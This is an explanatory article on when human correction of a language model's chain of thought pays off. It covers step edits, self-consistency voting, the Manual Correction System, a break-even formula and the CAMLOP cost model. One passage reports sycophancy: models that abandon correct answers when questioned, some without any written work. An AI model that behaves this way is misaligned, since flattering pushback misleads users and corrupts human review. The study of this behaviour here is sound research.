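# When to ask a person to correct a language model's reasoning

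## The decision to ask for a correction

In human correction of a language model's reasoning, a person checks the written steps by which the model works towards an answer and changes them where necessary. This is one form of what engineers call "human in the loop", in which a machine does most of the work and a person steps in at chosen points. A language model is a program that generates text piece by piece, following patterns learned from a very large body of writing. It can solve problems that take many steps, but it can also make an early mistake that carries through to the end. A person who catches the mistake may correct the answer, but checking takes several minutes, and the answer may already have been right.

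### Steps, agents and votes

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave the written steps their name. A chain of thought is a series of intermediate reasoning steps, in ordinary language, that leads to the final answer. Here is a short one, adapted from a sum that Cai, Chang and Han (2023), in *Human-in-the-Loop through Chain-of-Thought*, use to introduce their Manual Correction System, a method for sending doubtful chains to a person. A woman collects 16 eggs a day, eats 3 and sells the rest at $2 each. How much does she earn in a week? The model writes:

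- She has 16 − 3 = 13 eggs to sell each day.
- She earns 13 × 2 = $25 a day.
- In a week she earns 7 × 25 = $175.

The second line is wrong. The arithmetic in the third is correct but uses a wrong number. If a person changes 25 to 26 and lets the model continue from there, the last line becomes 7 × 26 = $182, which is right. This kind of edit is called a step correction. A person changes, adds or deletes one step, and the model then continues or answers again. The person only has to spot one bad line, not solve the problem, and the model has to redo the steps that depend on that line.

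Some wrong chains need only a small correction. Wei and colleagues read 50 wrong chains from LaMDA 137B, a Google model of the time, and judged 46% of them almost correct, with faults such as a calculator error or a single missing step. The other 54% had major errors of understanding or coherence that a quick edit would not have fixed. Leading models no longer fail at simple arithmetic word problems, but the same pattern has appeared in harder material. In *Deep Interaction*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied university-entrance and college science questions and found that flawed chains usually start correctly, go clearly wrong in the middle, and then continue with a plan that may still be sound but rests on the earlier mistake.

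Wei and colleagues got their chains by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. Developers have since trained models to produce explicit reasoning steps themselves, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as using more computation at the time of use. A model that writes a long chain of thought before it answers is called a reasoning model. The chains can be very long, leaving a checker with far more than three lines to read. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (Wu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one open model, GPT-OSS, needed more than six minutes on average for a problem from a programming benchmark.

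An agent carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching the web or editing files. When a wrong step is an action, correcting it can mean undoing its effects as well as fixing the text.

Comparing several chains of reasoning can also catch slips without a person's help. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had the model write many chains for the same problem, with some randomness in each, and took the most common final answer. If five chains for the egg problem end in 182, 175, 182, 203 and 182, the chosen answer is 182, and the slip in the second chain doesn't affect it. With 40 chains per problem, self-consistency raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on a set of grade-school word problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. The method fails when most of the chains share the same mistake.

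### Mistakes and missing facts

The egg problem included all the information needed to solve it, so the model could have avoided its mistake. A request for help in that case is a request for a correction, where a request is any point at which the system stops to ask for a person's attention. If the question had left out the price of an egg, the model could not have found it by multiplying more carefully or by taking a vote among forty chains. It would have needed a clarification, which is information about the task that the person has and the model lacks.

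Real tasks often leave out information that a model needs. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes two coding agents that stop at the same moment and wait for the same person. One has to total each day's sales and needs to know which time zone to use. The other is writing a shop's checkout page and asks whether a customer may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Neither agent has made a mistake. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) argues that if an instruction to book a flight to London gives no budget or preferred departure time, even the most capable model cannot settle those details without outside input.

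The person isn't always the only source for a detail the instructions leave out. Wang, Liu and Wang point out that the detail is sometimes already recorded in previous orders, in the tests that come with a piece of software, or in the person's own calendar. An agent that can search may do better to look before it asks.

A single confidence score doesn't show whether an agent is unsure which action to take or the request is incomplete. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, gives the example of a shopping agent that reports low confidence. The agent should proceed carefully if the cause is that many similar products fit the description, but it should ask if the user typed "find me a shirt" with no size or colour. Matsnev therefore has the agent report one number for its confidence in the next action and another for how incomplete the request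 seems.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports why the company's coding agent, Claude Code, stopped during tasks and why people interrupted it. When the agent stopped on its own, the most common reason (35% of stops) was to offer a choice between approaches. Another 13% of stops were to clarify vague requests, and 12% were to get missing credentials or access. Most of these stops were for clarification or something close to it. In 32% of interruptions, people provided missing technical context or corrections, but the paper doesn't separate the two. A Claude model classified the reasons, so the percentages are rough. They suggest that an agent that chooses when to ask will mainly ask what the person wants, and much less often whether its own reasoning is sound.

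### The break-even condition

Corrections and clarifications face the same test. A request is worthwhile only if its expected gain exceeds its full cost. Five quantities settle it:

- p, the chance that the answer would be wrong if nobody stepped in;
- r, the chance that asking repairs a wrong answer;
- d, the chance that asking spoils a right one;
- V, the value of a right answer over a wrong one;
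- c, the cost of the request in reading, editing, interruption and delay.

Count a wrong answer as worth nothing and a right one as worth V. Without a request, the expected value is (1−p)·V. With a request, the right answers that survive contribute (1−p)·(1−d)·V, the repaired ones contribute p·r·V, and the cost c comes off the total. Subtract the one from the other and the rule is to ask if

**p·r·V − (1−p)·d·V > c**

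For a correction, r is the product of three probabilities: that the person notices the error (the find rate), that the person corrects it (the fix rate), and that the model then reaches the right answer (the follow rate). The follow rate is often below 1. Zhou and colleagues took up their work because a model told of its error may agree and then repeat the same error at the same step. Wu and colleagues found that the performance of reasoning models could fall by up to 60% when new information about the task arrived late in their reasoning.

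People most often forget the term d. A reviewer can "fix" a line that was right, and a model can drop a right answer simply because someone has questioned it. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, lists correct output that a reviewer needlessly changes among the outcomes that any count of human review should record. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes giving way to pushback that contains no new information from correcting a wrong answer once relevant evidence arrives. The first belongs in d and the second in the follow rate. Models differ a good deal in how they respond to being questioned. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven frontier models with about 760,000 scripted replays and found that one reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another abandoned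 correct answers without any written work.

The cost c also has parts that are easy to miss. Wang, Liu and Wang model agents that share one person, and assign separate costs to the interruption when a question arrives, the time the person takes to answer, and every period in which the task stays unfinished.

The numbers in this example are invented, only to show how the condition behaves. Suppose the find rate is 0.7 and the fix and follow rates are each 0.9, so that r = 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.567. Suppose also that d is 0.02 and c is $3, which is three minutes' pay at $60 an hour.

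Asking a person to correct a model's reasoning on 1,000 problems costs $3,000. If the model is wrong on 20% of them, asking repairs about 113 of the 200 wrong answers and spoils 16 of the 800 right ones, for a net gain of about 97 right answers at roughly $31 each. Asking is therefore worthwhile only if a right answer is worth more than about $31. If the model is wrong on 5% of the problems, asking repairs about 28 of the 50 wrong answers and spoils 19 of the 950 right ones, for a net gain of a little over 9 right answers at about $321 each.

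| Chance the answer is wrong (p) | Asking pays if V is above about |
|---|---|
| 50% | $11 |
| 20% | $31 |
| 10% | $78 |
| 5% | $321 |
| 4% | $862 |
| 3.4% or less | no value is high enough |

The last row gives the value of p at which asking spoils as many answers as it repairs. This value is d/(r + d), here about 3.4%, and does not depend on V or c. When p is lower, asking does harm even if the person's time is not counted.

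This floor can be much higher. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) describes a chemistry model that, when told its answer was wrong, abandoned 22–32% of its correct answers and fixed only about 6% of its wrong ones. By the formula, the message does net harm at those rates unless the model is wrong at least about four times out of five. The experiment was harsh because the model got the message whether or not its answer was wrong and did not see its earlier reasoning. A reviewer who reads the steps and points to a particular line should do far better, but just asking "are you sure?" is closer to what the experiment tested.

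It also follows that a high chance of error is not by itself a reason to ask. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a test set of 720 answers, half of them wrong, with room to review 144. Ranking the answers by risk alone caught almost as many wrong ones as ranking them by risk, ease of repair and severity together. But the available evidence could repair only about 43 of the wrong answers caught by the risk-only ranking, against about 102 under the fuller one. No human reviewers took part, and fixed rules decided what counted as repairable, so the size of the gap means little outside the test. The condition does predict the gap's direction, because p matters only when multiplied by r.

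### Better models and the bar for interrupting

A better model has a lower p, which raises the threshold for interrupting a person. In the table, cutting the error rate from 20% to 5%, a factor of four, multiplies the threshold by ten. The threshold rises even faster if the remaining mistakes are harder to see. If the invented find rate falls from 0.7 to 0.4, the floor rises from 3.4% to 5.8%, so checking a model that is wrong 5% of the time does more harm than good, however little effort the check takes.

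Anthropic's figures are consistent with this. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of the company's own staff doubled, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This isn't proof, because people's habits and choice of tasks were changing over the same months. People also give larger jobs to models they trust, which raises V. A payroll run, for example, easily exceeds a threshold of $321 that a homework sum would not reach.

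This reasoning applies only partly to clarifications. A more capable model multiplies more reliably, but it has no better access to a preference that nobody wrote down, so for such gaps p falls slowly or not at all. The person also knows from the question what to supply, which removes the find rate from the product. With the other invented figures unchanged, r rises to 0.81 and the threshold at p = 5% drops from $321 to about $140. As models improve, sensible requests will probably shift from "check this step" towards "which of these did you want?"

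The condition is hard to apply because the system has to estimate p, r and V before anyone knows the answer. *LHAW* (2026), a study of long tasks with details missing from the instructions, concludes that current agents lack a robust way of asking only when the information is worth more than the interruption. People who accept the arithmetic therefore still disagree about what to do, and there are four main views. The first is that a person should correct single doubtful steps, because one line is quicker to check than a whole problem. The second is that the system should ask only when the expected improvement in its decision, which decision theorists call the value of information, outweighs the burden of asking. The third is that the system should use more computation instead, through more chains, longer chains or automatic checks, and save human time for what machines cannot settle. The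 fourth is that people should be involved only before the work begins, to settle what they want, and after it ends, to judge the result.

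## The case for correcting single reasoning steps

People who favour correcting single steps argue that checking one line is easier than solving a whole problem, and Cai and colleagues built the Manual Correction System (MCS) on that claim. To solve a word problem, a person has to work out what the question asks, pick the relevant numbers, choose the operations and carry them out in order. Checking a finished chain of thought only requires comparing each line with the question and the lines above it.

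The person can also save time by checking only some of the problems. A model answers many problems correctly without help, so if some signal picks out the doubtful ones, the person can skip the rest. This saving multiplies with the time saved by correcting a problem instead of solving it. A person who checks 40% of the problems, and spends half as long on each as it would take to solve, does a fifth of the work of someone who solves everything by hand.

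These proportions come from Cai and colleagues' work on SingleEq, a set of 508 short, one-equation word problems. People took an average of 30 seconds per problem to check and correct steps, and 60 seconds to redo the whole chain. On GSM8K, a set of 1,319 multi-step grade-school problems, the times were 45 and 77 seconds. Step correction was quicker on all twelve of their datasets, though on one the difference was only 4 seconds (36 against 40). The paper gives averages without the number of people timed, so small differences are weak evidence. In the break-even condition, correcting steps lowers the cost c, and picking out doubtful problems raises p, the chance of error among the problems the person sees.

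### The four stages and the three edits

All the experiments used text-davinci-002, a version of the GPT-3 model from the company OpenAI. It belongs to the generation before ChatGPT, so the accuracies below are history. The method has four stages:

1. The model reads a problem, with worked examples in the prompt, and writes five chains of thought with some randomness in each.
2. A program measures how much the five final answers disagree, ranks all the problems by that measure and sends the top 40% to a person.
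3. The person reads the most probable chain for each of those problems and corrects its faulty steps.
4. The model receives the question again with the corrected steps and writes a new answer, this time without randomness.

In the third stage the person may modify, delete or add a step, which Cai and colleagues define as one sentence. They illustrate each edit with a short problem. In the first, the model has to find the number with 3 hundreds, 8 tens and 3 ones. It sets up the right sum but gets 303, and the person modifies the result to 383. In the second, Clarence has 5 oranges, gets 3 more and then buys 9 Skittles. The model correctly reaches 8 oranges but then subtracts the Skittles and gets −1, so the person deletes the subtraction step.

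The third example needs a step added. A park has 83 trees, of which 36 are willows and the rest oaks, and the question is how many more oaks there are than willows. The model works out that there are 47 oaks and gives 47 as the answer. The person adds the missing step, 47 − 36 = 11.

In all three examples the edited chain ends on the right answer, so the model has almost nothing left to work out in the fourth stage. The person has in effect solved the problem, using the model's chain as a first draft. That still saves work, but we can't tell from these examples whether a model would use a correction made in the middle of a long chain in the steps that follow. The chains in Cai and colleagues' easier datasets are so short that most corrections probably fall close to the end.

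### Measuring disagreement

The measure in the second stage is called diversity entropy. Let *p*ₐ be the share of the sampled chains that end in the answer *a*. Then

**DE = −Σ *p*ₐ ln *p*ₐ**

where the sum runs over the different answers and ln is the natural logarithm. If all five chains give the same answer, its share is 1, the logarithm of 1 is 0, and the diversity entropy is 0. If the answers split three against two, the shares are 0.6 and 0.4, and the formula gives −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) = 0.67. A split of two, two and one gives 1.05. Five different answers give the maximum for five samples, 1.61.

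Cai and colleagues trust the measure because a problem has many possible wrong answers and few sound routes to the right one, so correct chains should agree on an answer more often than incorrect ones. Wang and colleagues had already suggested in 2022 using agreement among samples to estimate the model's uncertainty, and had found that 5 or 10 samples gave most of the benefit of voting.

*Active Prompting with Chain-of-Thought for Large Language Models* (2023) used the same formula a few months before MCS, but had people write out worked solutions to the questions on which the model was most uncertain. In a pilot study, measures based on how the model's answers varied were much better at identifying those questions than the model's stated confidence.

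Diversity entropy uses only the final answers, so it can't identify the faulty step, and the person still has to find it. It also gives a three–two split the same score whether the three are right or wrong. With five samples it can take only seven different values, so a ranking of a thousand problems contains long runs of ties.

Sending the top 40% to a person also requires a whole batch of problems to rank. A system that handles problems one at a time would need a fixed cut-off, and the right one would depend on the material. A cut-off of "any disagreement" would select 27% of the problems on SingleEq and 81% on GSM8K.

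### What the corrections achieved

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on five of the twelve datasets. AQuA consists of multiple-choice algebra questions. In Letter, the model must join the last letters of several words, so "Lady Gaga" becomes "ya". The test used four words, more than the worked examples contained. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that depend on background facts, such as whether a pear would sink in water. The last column shows results when people checked every chain and no vote was taken.

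| Dataset | One chain | Vote of five | MCS | MCS with vote | Every chain checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SingleEq | 85.04 | 89.17 | 92.51 | 94.09 | 94.09 |
| GSM8K | 56.48 | 58.85 | 61.56 | 62.92 | 63.76 |
| AQuA | 40.55 | 38.19 | 44.09 | 41.34 | 47.64 |
| Letter | 49.20 | 54.40 | 75.40 | 78.40 | 93.80 |
| StrategyQA | 60.13 | 61.40 | 60.88 | 62.23 | 60.88 |

The filter worked best on SingleEq, where checking 40% of the problems added 7.47 points, out of the 9.05 that checking all of them would have added. That is 83% of the possible gain, while checking a random 40% would have captured about 40% of it. The filter captured 70% on GSM8K, 59% on Letter and 50% on AQuA, so it helped on all four datasets, though only slightly on AQuA.

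The first checks improved accuracy the most. When people corrected only the top 20% of SingleEq problems, accuracy reached 91.00%, and correcting the next 20% added 1.5 points. Cai and colleagues set their threshold at 40% because accuracy levelled off between 20% and 40% on most datasets. Their graphs cover three easy datasets, in which the sampled answers disagreed on between a quarter and two-fifths of the problems. The remaining problems all have an entropy of zero, so the filter cannot rank them and a plateau is to be expected. The plateau gives little guidance for a harder dataset such as GSM8K, where a 40% threshold leaves unchecked about half of the problems on which the answers disagree.

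Letter shows the largest gain, 26 points, but the task makes the method look more useful than it is. A person who checks whether the last letter of "Gaga" is "a" has almost found the answer already, and a few lines of code would solve the task without mistakes.

The fairest test of human correction is how much it improves on voting alone, since the system has to draw the five samples anyway. Correction added 4.9 points to the vote's score on SingleEq, 4.1 on GSM8K and 0.8 on StrategyQA. On AQuA, voting lowered the model's score, and combining it with correction gave a lower score than correction alone. More samples could also replace some of the human work. On SingleEq, a vote of ten chains reached 92.49%, almost the same as the 92.51% that MCS reached with five chains and a person. The same paper proposes an economic model, CAMLOP, for comparing the costs of such approaches.

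Cai and colleagues argue that voting helps when the model has misread the question in some of its reasoning chains, while people are better at correcting calculations. Results on the Coinflip dataset, which asks whether a coin is still heads up after several people have flipped it or left it alone, fit the claim about voting. Human correction left accuracy at 81.4%, while voting raised it to 93.2%. The division can't be strict, though, because voting also removes an isolated calculation error, as in the egg problem.

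### How many mistakes a step edit can repair

Cai and colleagues write that most faulty chains can be corrected by editing single steps, but the data in their appendix point the other way. They sorted the model's errors by the edit that would repair them, with a separate category for errors that no step edit could repair. In nine of the twelve datasets, most errors fall into that last category, including 478 errors (84%) on GSM8K and every error on Coinflip. Of the remaining GSM8K errors, 54 needed a modified step, 25 a deletion and 11 an addition. Most errors are repairable in the other three datasets, which are Letter and two easy arithmetic sets.

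The unrepairable errors include misread questions, wrong formulas and chains whose whole structure is wrong. People who favour step correction assume that the chain is mostly sound, with one bad line. If the model has misread the question, every line may follow from the one above, so there is no single line to change. The person correcting it has to start again and loses the time saved by checking steps.

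Some of the error counts are unreliable. The appendix lists 28 errors for SingleEq, but an accuracy of 85.04% on 508 problems implies 76. The labels for SingleEq and SingleOp, another easy set, may be swapped, because each column fits the other set better. For StrategyQA, the appendix lists 108 errors, but the accuracy implies about 900.

The results of checking every chain give an estimate that doesn't depend on those counts. Full checking raised GSM8K accuracy by 7.28 points, from 56.48% to 63.76%. The model had been getting 43.52% of the problems wrong, so full checking repaired about one error in six. By the same calculation, it repaired 88% of the errors in Letter, 61% in SingleEq, 12% in AQuA and 2% in StrategyQA. It repaired more than half of the errors in only three of the twelve datasets, which agrees with the general pattern in the error tables.

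These percentages are close to r in the break-even condition, the chance that asking repairs a wrong answer. They slightly underestimate r because they subtract any right answers that the checkers spoiled. On GSM8K, r was at best a little above 0.17, less than a third of the 0.567 in the first section's invented example. The checkers were told to examine every chain thoroughly, so most of the shortfall probably comes from the fix and follow rates rather than the find rate, but Cai and colleagues didn't measure the three separately. Later methods let the person do more. For example, Zhou and colleagues let users add guidance for the steps after an edit.

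In an earlier and more encouraging analysis of GSM8K mistakes, Wei and colleagues judged 46% of 50 wrong chains almost correct, nearly three times the share that Cai and colleagues found repairable. The sample was small, but chance alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The two groups studied different models and measured different things. Wei and colleagues judged whether a chain as written was close to correct, while Cai and colleagues looked for an edit that would lead to the right answer. A chain that is one step short of correct can still end in a wrong answer after someone edits it.

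Because the repair rate is low, correcting chains also probably takes more time per extra right answer than solving the problems from scratch, even though it takes less time in total. On GSM8K, a 40% threshold sends 528 problems to a person. Correcting them at 45 seconds each takes 6.6 hours and adds about 67 right answers, or nearly six minutes per extra answer. Solving the same problems from scratch, at 77 seconds each, would take 11.3 hours. But roughly half of the flagged answers are wrong, so a person who solved nine problems in ten correctly would add about 220 right answers, at around three minutes each. The nine-in-ten rate is a guess, but solving from scratch would still take less time per extra answer on GSM8K at any rate above about 70%.

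On SingleEq, by contrast, step correction took less time per extra correct answer than solving from scratch would. It gained about 38 correct answers in 1.7 hours, or 2.7 minutes each. Solving the 203 flagged problems from scratch would take twice as long and, with the same assumed success rate, require about four minutes per extra correct answer. The central claim of the case for step correction, that checking takes less time than solving, therefore holds per problem in both sets, but it holds per repaired answer only where a step edit can fix most mistakes.

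### Where the filter finds errors and where it misses them

The repair rate limits what people can do with a flagged problem, and the filter adds another limit because people never see the errors it misses. Cai and colleagues divided each dataset into problems on which all five samples agreed and problems on which at least one differed, and reported the accuracy of each group. The percentages below are calculated from those accuracies.

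| Dataset | Problems with disagreement | Wrong where samples disagree | Wrong where all five agree | Share of all errors where all five agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SingleEq | 27% | 49% | 2% | 11% |
| GSM8K | 81% | 52% | 7% | 3% |
| AQuA | 81% | 63% | 48% | 15% |
| Letter | 65% | 64% | 28% | 19% |
| StrategyQA | 34% | 51% | 34% | 56% |

The filter works as intended on SingleEq. About 68 of the 76 errors fall among the 139 problems with disagreement, so a person who reads roughly a quarter of the chains sees nine-tenths of the errors. About half of the chains in that group are wrong.

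On GSM8K, disagreement flags an even larger share of the errors, 97%, but only because it flags four problems out of five. A person would have to check all of them, and almost half of the flagged answers would be right. A careful checker should at least find little to change in the chains behind those right answers. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains that had led to right answers and found the reasoning sound in 48.

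The measure fails on StrategyQA. More than half of the errors, about 506 out of 906, occur on questions where all five samples agree. The model gets a third of these questions wrong, though it seems most certain about them. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help, because unanimous answers have zero entropy whether they are right or wrong.

Part of the reason is that these are yes-or-no questions. The argument for diversity entropy depends on there being many ways to be wrong, but a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so any two chains that fail will agree. That can't be the whole explanation, because Coinflip also has two possible answers and the model was right on 98.7% of its unanimous cases. The source of the mistakes probably matters too. A model may lose count of the coin flips in a different place each time, but if it has learned a false fact about pears, it will use that fact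 in every chain.

The filter misses a mistake when every sample gives the same wrong answer. If a model gives a particular wrong answer with probability q each time it tries a problem, five samples all give it with probability q⁵. For q = 0.5 this is 3%, so at least one sample nearly always differs. For q = 0.9 it is 59%. Taking 15 samples instead of 5 lowers that to 21%, but for q = 0.99 even 15 samples all agree on the wrong answer 86% of the time.

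Later research suggests that such mistakes make up a larger share of errors as models improve. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) examined "self-consistent errors", in which a model's default answer and 15 further samples all gave the same wrong answer. They tested nine models of different sizes from two families, Qwen and Llama, on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied across samples, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

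The same study tested a measure closely related to diversity entropy that groups answers by meaning before applying the formula. The score was the probability that the measure ranks a random wrong answer as more doubtful than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Scores ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied between samples, but from 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent errors. This failure follows from the definition, because an answer that never varies has the lowest possible entropy and so cannot rank as more doubtful than a right one. The questions tested knowledge more than long reasoning, so the results are more relevant to StrategyQA than to GSM8K.

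*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) gives more direct evidence for reasoning models. It measures how often two wrong answers, drawn independently for the same problem, are identical, and concludes that reasoning makes errors gather on the same answer instead of scattering. This contradicts the assumption MCS used to choose its problems, that a model's answers disagree when it makes mistakes. GPT-3's mistakes on short sums did produce such disagreement, but a filter built for them will miss a larger share of a reasoning model's mistakes.

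### What is left for a person to correct

Language models no longer need step correction on the problems where it did best. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, went through fifteen older test sets, removed badly written questions and corrected wrong answer keys. On the 100 SingleEq questions they kept, 22 of 24 models made no mistakes and the other two made one each. They put leading models' accuracy on the original GSM8K at about 95%.

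Vendrow and colleagues rejected 9 of 109 SingleEq questions (8%) as flawed, which also helps explain the limits that Cai and colleagues ran into. In the 2023 experiments, 6% of SingleEq answers stayed wrong after people had checked every chain, and flawed questions may have caused many of those errors. One rejected GSM8K question begins with ten cattle stalls and later refers to twenty. Correcting the model's steps can't settle which number the writer meant, so the question needs clarification. But flawed questions can't account for most of the GSM8K shortfall. Vendrow and colleagues rejected 26 of 300 GSM8K questions, about 9%, while 36% of the answers stayed wrong after full checking.

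At an error rate of 5%, the GSM8K repair rate would make step correction harmful. Of 1,000 answers, 50 would be wrong. With r at 0.17 and the first section's invented figure of 2% for right answers spoiled, checking everything would repair 8 or 9 answers and spoil 19. To break even, without counting their time, the checkers would have to repair 38% of the wrong answers, more than twice the share that Cai and colleagues' checkers repaired. Harder problems raise the error rate, but their chains are also longer, and a person will need more than 45 seconds to read one.

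## Putting prices on human and machine effort

Anyone who pays for both people and models has to decide how to divide the money between them. Cai and colleagues proposed a method for this, the Cost-utility Analysis Model for Human-in-the-Loop systems (CAMLOP), in the same paper as MCS. It treats human labour and model use as two goods and draws on the theory of consumer choice, which economists use to explain how a shopper divides a budget between goods.

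### The budget line and the indifference curve

Let x₁ be the amount of human labour, x₂ the amount of model use, p₁ and p₂ their prices per unit, and m the budget. A manager who spends the whole budget can buy any mix for which

**p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ = m**

The mixes of labour and model use that a fixed budget can buy form a straight line, called the budget line, on a graph with labour along the bottom and model use up the side. At the paper's prices, a minute of labour costs 12.5 cents and one run of the model costs 8 cents, so a dollar buys 8 minutes, 12.5 runs, or a mix such as 4 minutes and 6.25 runs.

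The budget line shows which mixes the manager can afford. A utility function describes her preferences by giving higher numbers to mixes she likes more. She is indifferent between mixes with the same number, and together they form an indifference curve. The best affordable mix is where the budget line just touches the highest indifference curve it reaches.

CAMLOP uses the Cobb-Douglas utility function, a textbook favourite because its algebra is easy:

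**u = x₁ᶜ · x₂ᵈ**

The exponents c and d are positive numbers that measure how strongly utility responds to each good. (They are unrelated to the cost c and the spoiling rate d in the break-even condition.) One more unit of labour adds about c·u/x₁ to utility, and one more unit of model use adds about d·u/x₂. At the best mix, the last cent must add the same amount whichever good it buys, because otherwise the manager could gain by moving that cent. So

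(c·u/x₁)/p₁ = (d·u/x₂)/p₂, which simplifies to c/(p₁x₁) = d/(p₂x₂).

Spending on each good is therefore proportional to its exponent. Since the two amounts add up to m, the best mix is

**x₁\* = (c/(c+d))·(m/p₁)** and **x₂\* = (d/(c+d))·(m/p₂)**

If the exponents are equal, half the money goes to each good.

### How the exponents were fitted

To find c and d, Cai and colleagues needed to know how much people liked the results of different mixes. They paid raters $10 an hour through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. After they excluded raters who failed an attention check, five raters for each method scored a random set of examples from 1 to 5. The published averages run from 81.6 to 90.8. The paper doesn't explain the change of scale, but if the scores were multiplied by 20, the worst method averaged 4.08 out of 5 and the best 4.54.

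A regression then gave an exponent of 2.05 for the model and 1.94 for the person. A regression should choose the exponents that bring predicted utility closest to the ratings, but the formula in the appendix contains no ratings, so it is unclear how these values were obtained. The formula is probably misprinted, since the text mentions mean squared error, the usual measure of the gap between prediction and observation.

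The data are a more serious problem. If the raters scored only the seven plans in the paper's cost table, every plan that combined a person with the model used six model runs, so the data can't show what a seventh or a twentieth run would add to a person's work.

### The SingleEq cost table

Cai and colleagues worked out costs for SingleEq and built every figure from three unit costs:

- **One model run: $0.08 and 0.8 seconds.** OpenAI charged $0.02 per 1,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and the paper assumes about 4,000 tokens a run.
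- **One problem solved by a person: $0.125 and 60 seconds.** The wage is $7.50 an hour, which the paper takes as the US minimum.
- **One chain checked and corrected by a person: $0.0625 and 30 seconds**, at the same wage.

MCS runs the model six times per problem, five times to sample chains and once more after the correction. When 40% of problems go to a person, the cost per problem is 6 × $0.08 + 0.4 × $0.0625 = $0.48 + $0.025 = $0.505, and the time is 6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 30 = 4.8 + 12 = 16.8 seconds. A vote over the same five samples adds no cost.

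| Plan | Money | Time | Accuracy | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chain | $0.08 | 0.8 s | 85.04% | 81.6 |
| Vote of ten chains | $0.80 | 8 s | 92.49% | 85.8 |
| Person alone | $0.125 | 60 s | 93.20% | 86.4 |
| MCS, 20% checked | $0.4925 | 10.8 s | 91.00% | 84.2 |
| MCS, 40% checked | $0.505 | 16.8 s | 92.51% | 85.6 |
| MCS with vote, 40% checked | $0.505 | 16.8 s | 94.09% | 90.8 |

MCS with a vote cost four times as much as a person alone and was less than one percentage point more accurate, so each extra right answer cost about $43. Cai and colleagues nevertheless conclude from their figures that MCS with a vote gives the best balance of cost and utility.

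MCS cut the human time per problem from 60 seconds to 12. At $7.50 an hour, the 48 seconds saved were worth 10 cents, while the model runs cost 48 cents. At the paper's price for model runs, MCS is cheaper than a person working alone only if that person earns more than $36 an hour.

The model runs were probably cheaper than the paper assumes. It assumes 4,000 tokens per run, close to the model's limit of 4,096, but its prompt of eight short worked examples comes to under 1,000 by a rough count. At 1,000 tokens, a run costs 2 cents and MCS costs 14.5 cents, just above the price of a person alone. The formula also includes the cost of a sixth run for every problem, although only the 40% that a person corrects need one.

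### Testing the fitted function

With exponents of 2.05 and 1.94, the best mix always spends 2.05/3.99, or about 51%, of the budget on the model and 49% on people, whatever the prices. If model runs became a thousand times cheaper, the formula would call for a thousand times as many runs and the same amount of human labour. A manager who uses it will always find that cheaper models don't mean fewer checkers, because the Cobb-Douglas form assumes this before anyone collects data.

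The formula's result also differs from the paper's recommended plan. In MCS, 95% of the money went to the model. For the same 50.5 cents, the formula gives about three model runs and almost two minutes of human labour, although a person can solve these problems from scratch in one minute.

Because the function multiplies its two inputs, any plan that omits either one has a utility of zero. But raters gave scores of 81.6 to a single reasoning chain with no person and 86.4 to a person with no model.

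Utility also fails to rank the mixes correctly, even if the size of the numbers doesn't matter. MCS with a vote and MCS without one use identical amounts of labour and model time, so they must have the same utility, yet their ratings differ by 5.2 points, more than the 4.8 points between a person alone and a single chain. Taking a vote over samples already drawn seems to have mattered more to the raters than whether a person or a machine did the work, although with five raters per method, much of either gap could be due to chance.

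The predicted size of the effects is also wrong. Raising the share checked from 20% to 40% doubles the human labour and leaves the number of runs unchanged, so predicted utility rises by a factor of 2^1.94, or about 3.8, whereas the ratings rose by about 2%.

Better data might correct the exponents, but CAMLOP also lacks two quantities that the decision depends on. It has no term for the stakes, so it gives the same mix of human and machine effort for a homework sum and a payroll run. It also treats human labour only as a total amount, without indicating which problem the person should look at. The break-even condition accounts for the stakes through the value of a right answer, and for the choice of problem through the chance that this particular answer is wrong. The paper's definition of cost allows for effects on employees and delivery times, which could cover interruption, but its calculation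 leaves them out.

If a right answer is worth V dollars, the best plan is the one with the highest value of accuracy × V minus cost. At 2023 prices, a single chain is best when V is below about 55 cents, a person alone from there to about $43, and MCS with a vote above that. A vote of ten chains is never best, because a person alone is cheaper and more accurate. Unlike the fitted function, this rule can give different answers for different jobs.

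### The same work at current prices

The paper's price for GPT-3 equals $20 per million tokens. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists its small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, at $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written. In July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of its smallest model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by roughly 80%, to $0.20 and $1.20, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). OpenAI now charges business customers at most half as much for the newer GPT-6 Luna.

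The paper assumed a run of 4,000 tokens, nearly all of them prompt. Such a run used to cost 8 cents and now costs about 0.05 cents on Haiku 5.5, so six runs cost about 0.3 cents. At these prices, human labour makes up about 90% of the cost of MCS, up from 5% in 2023.

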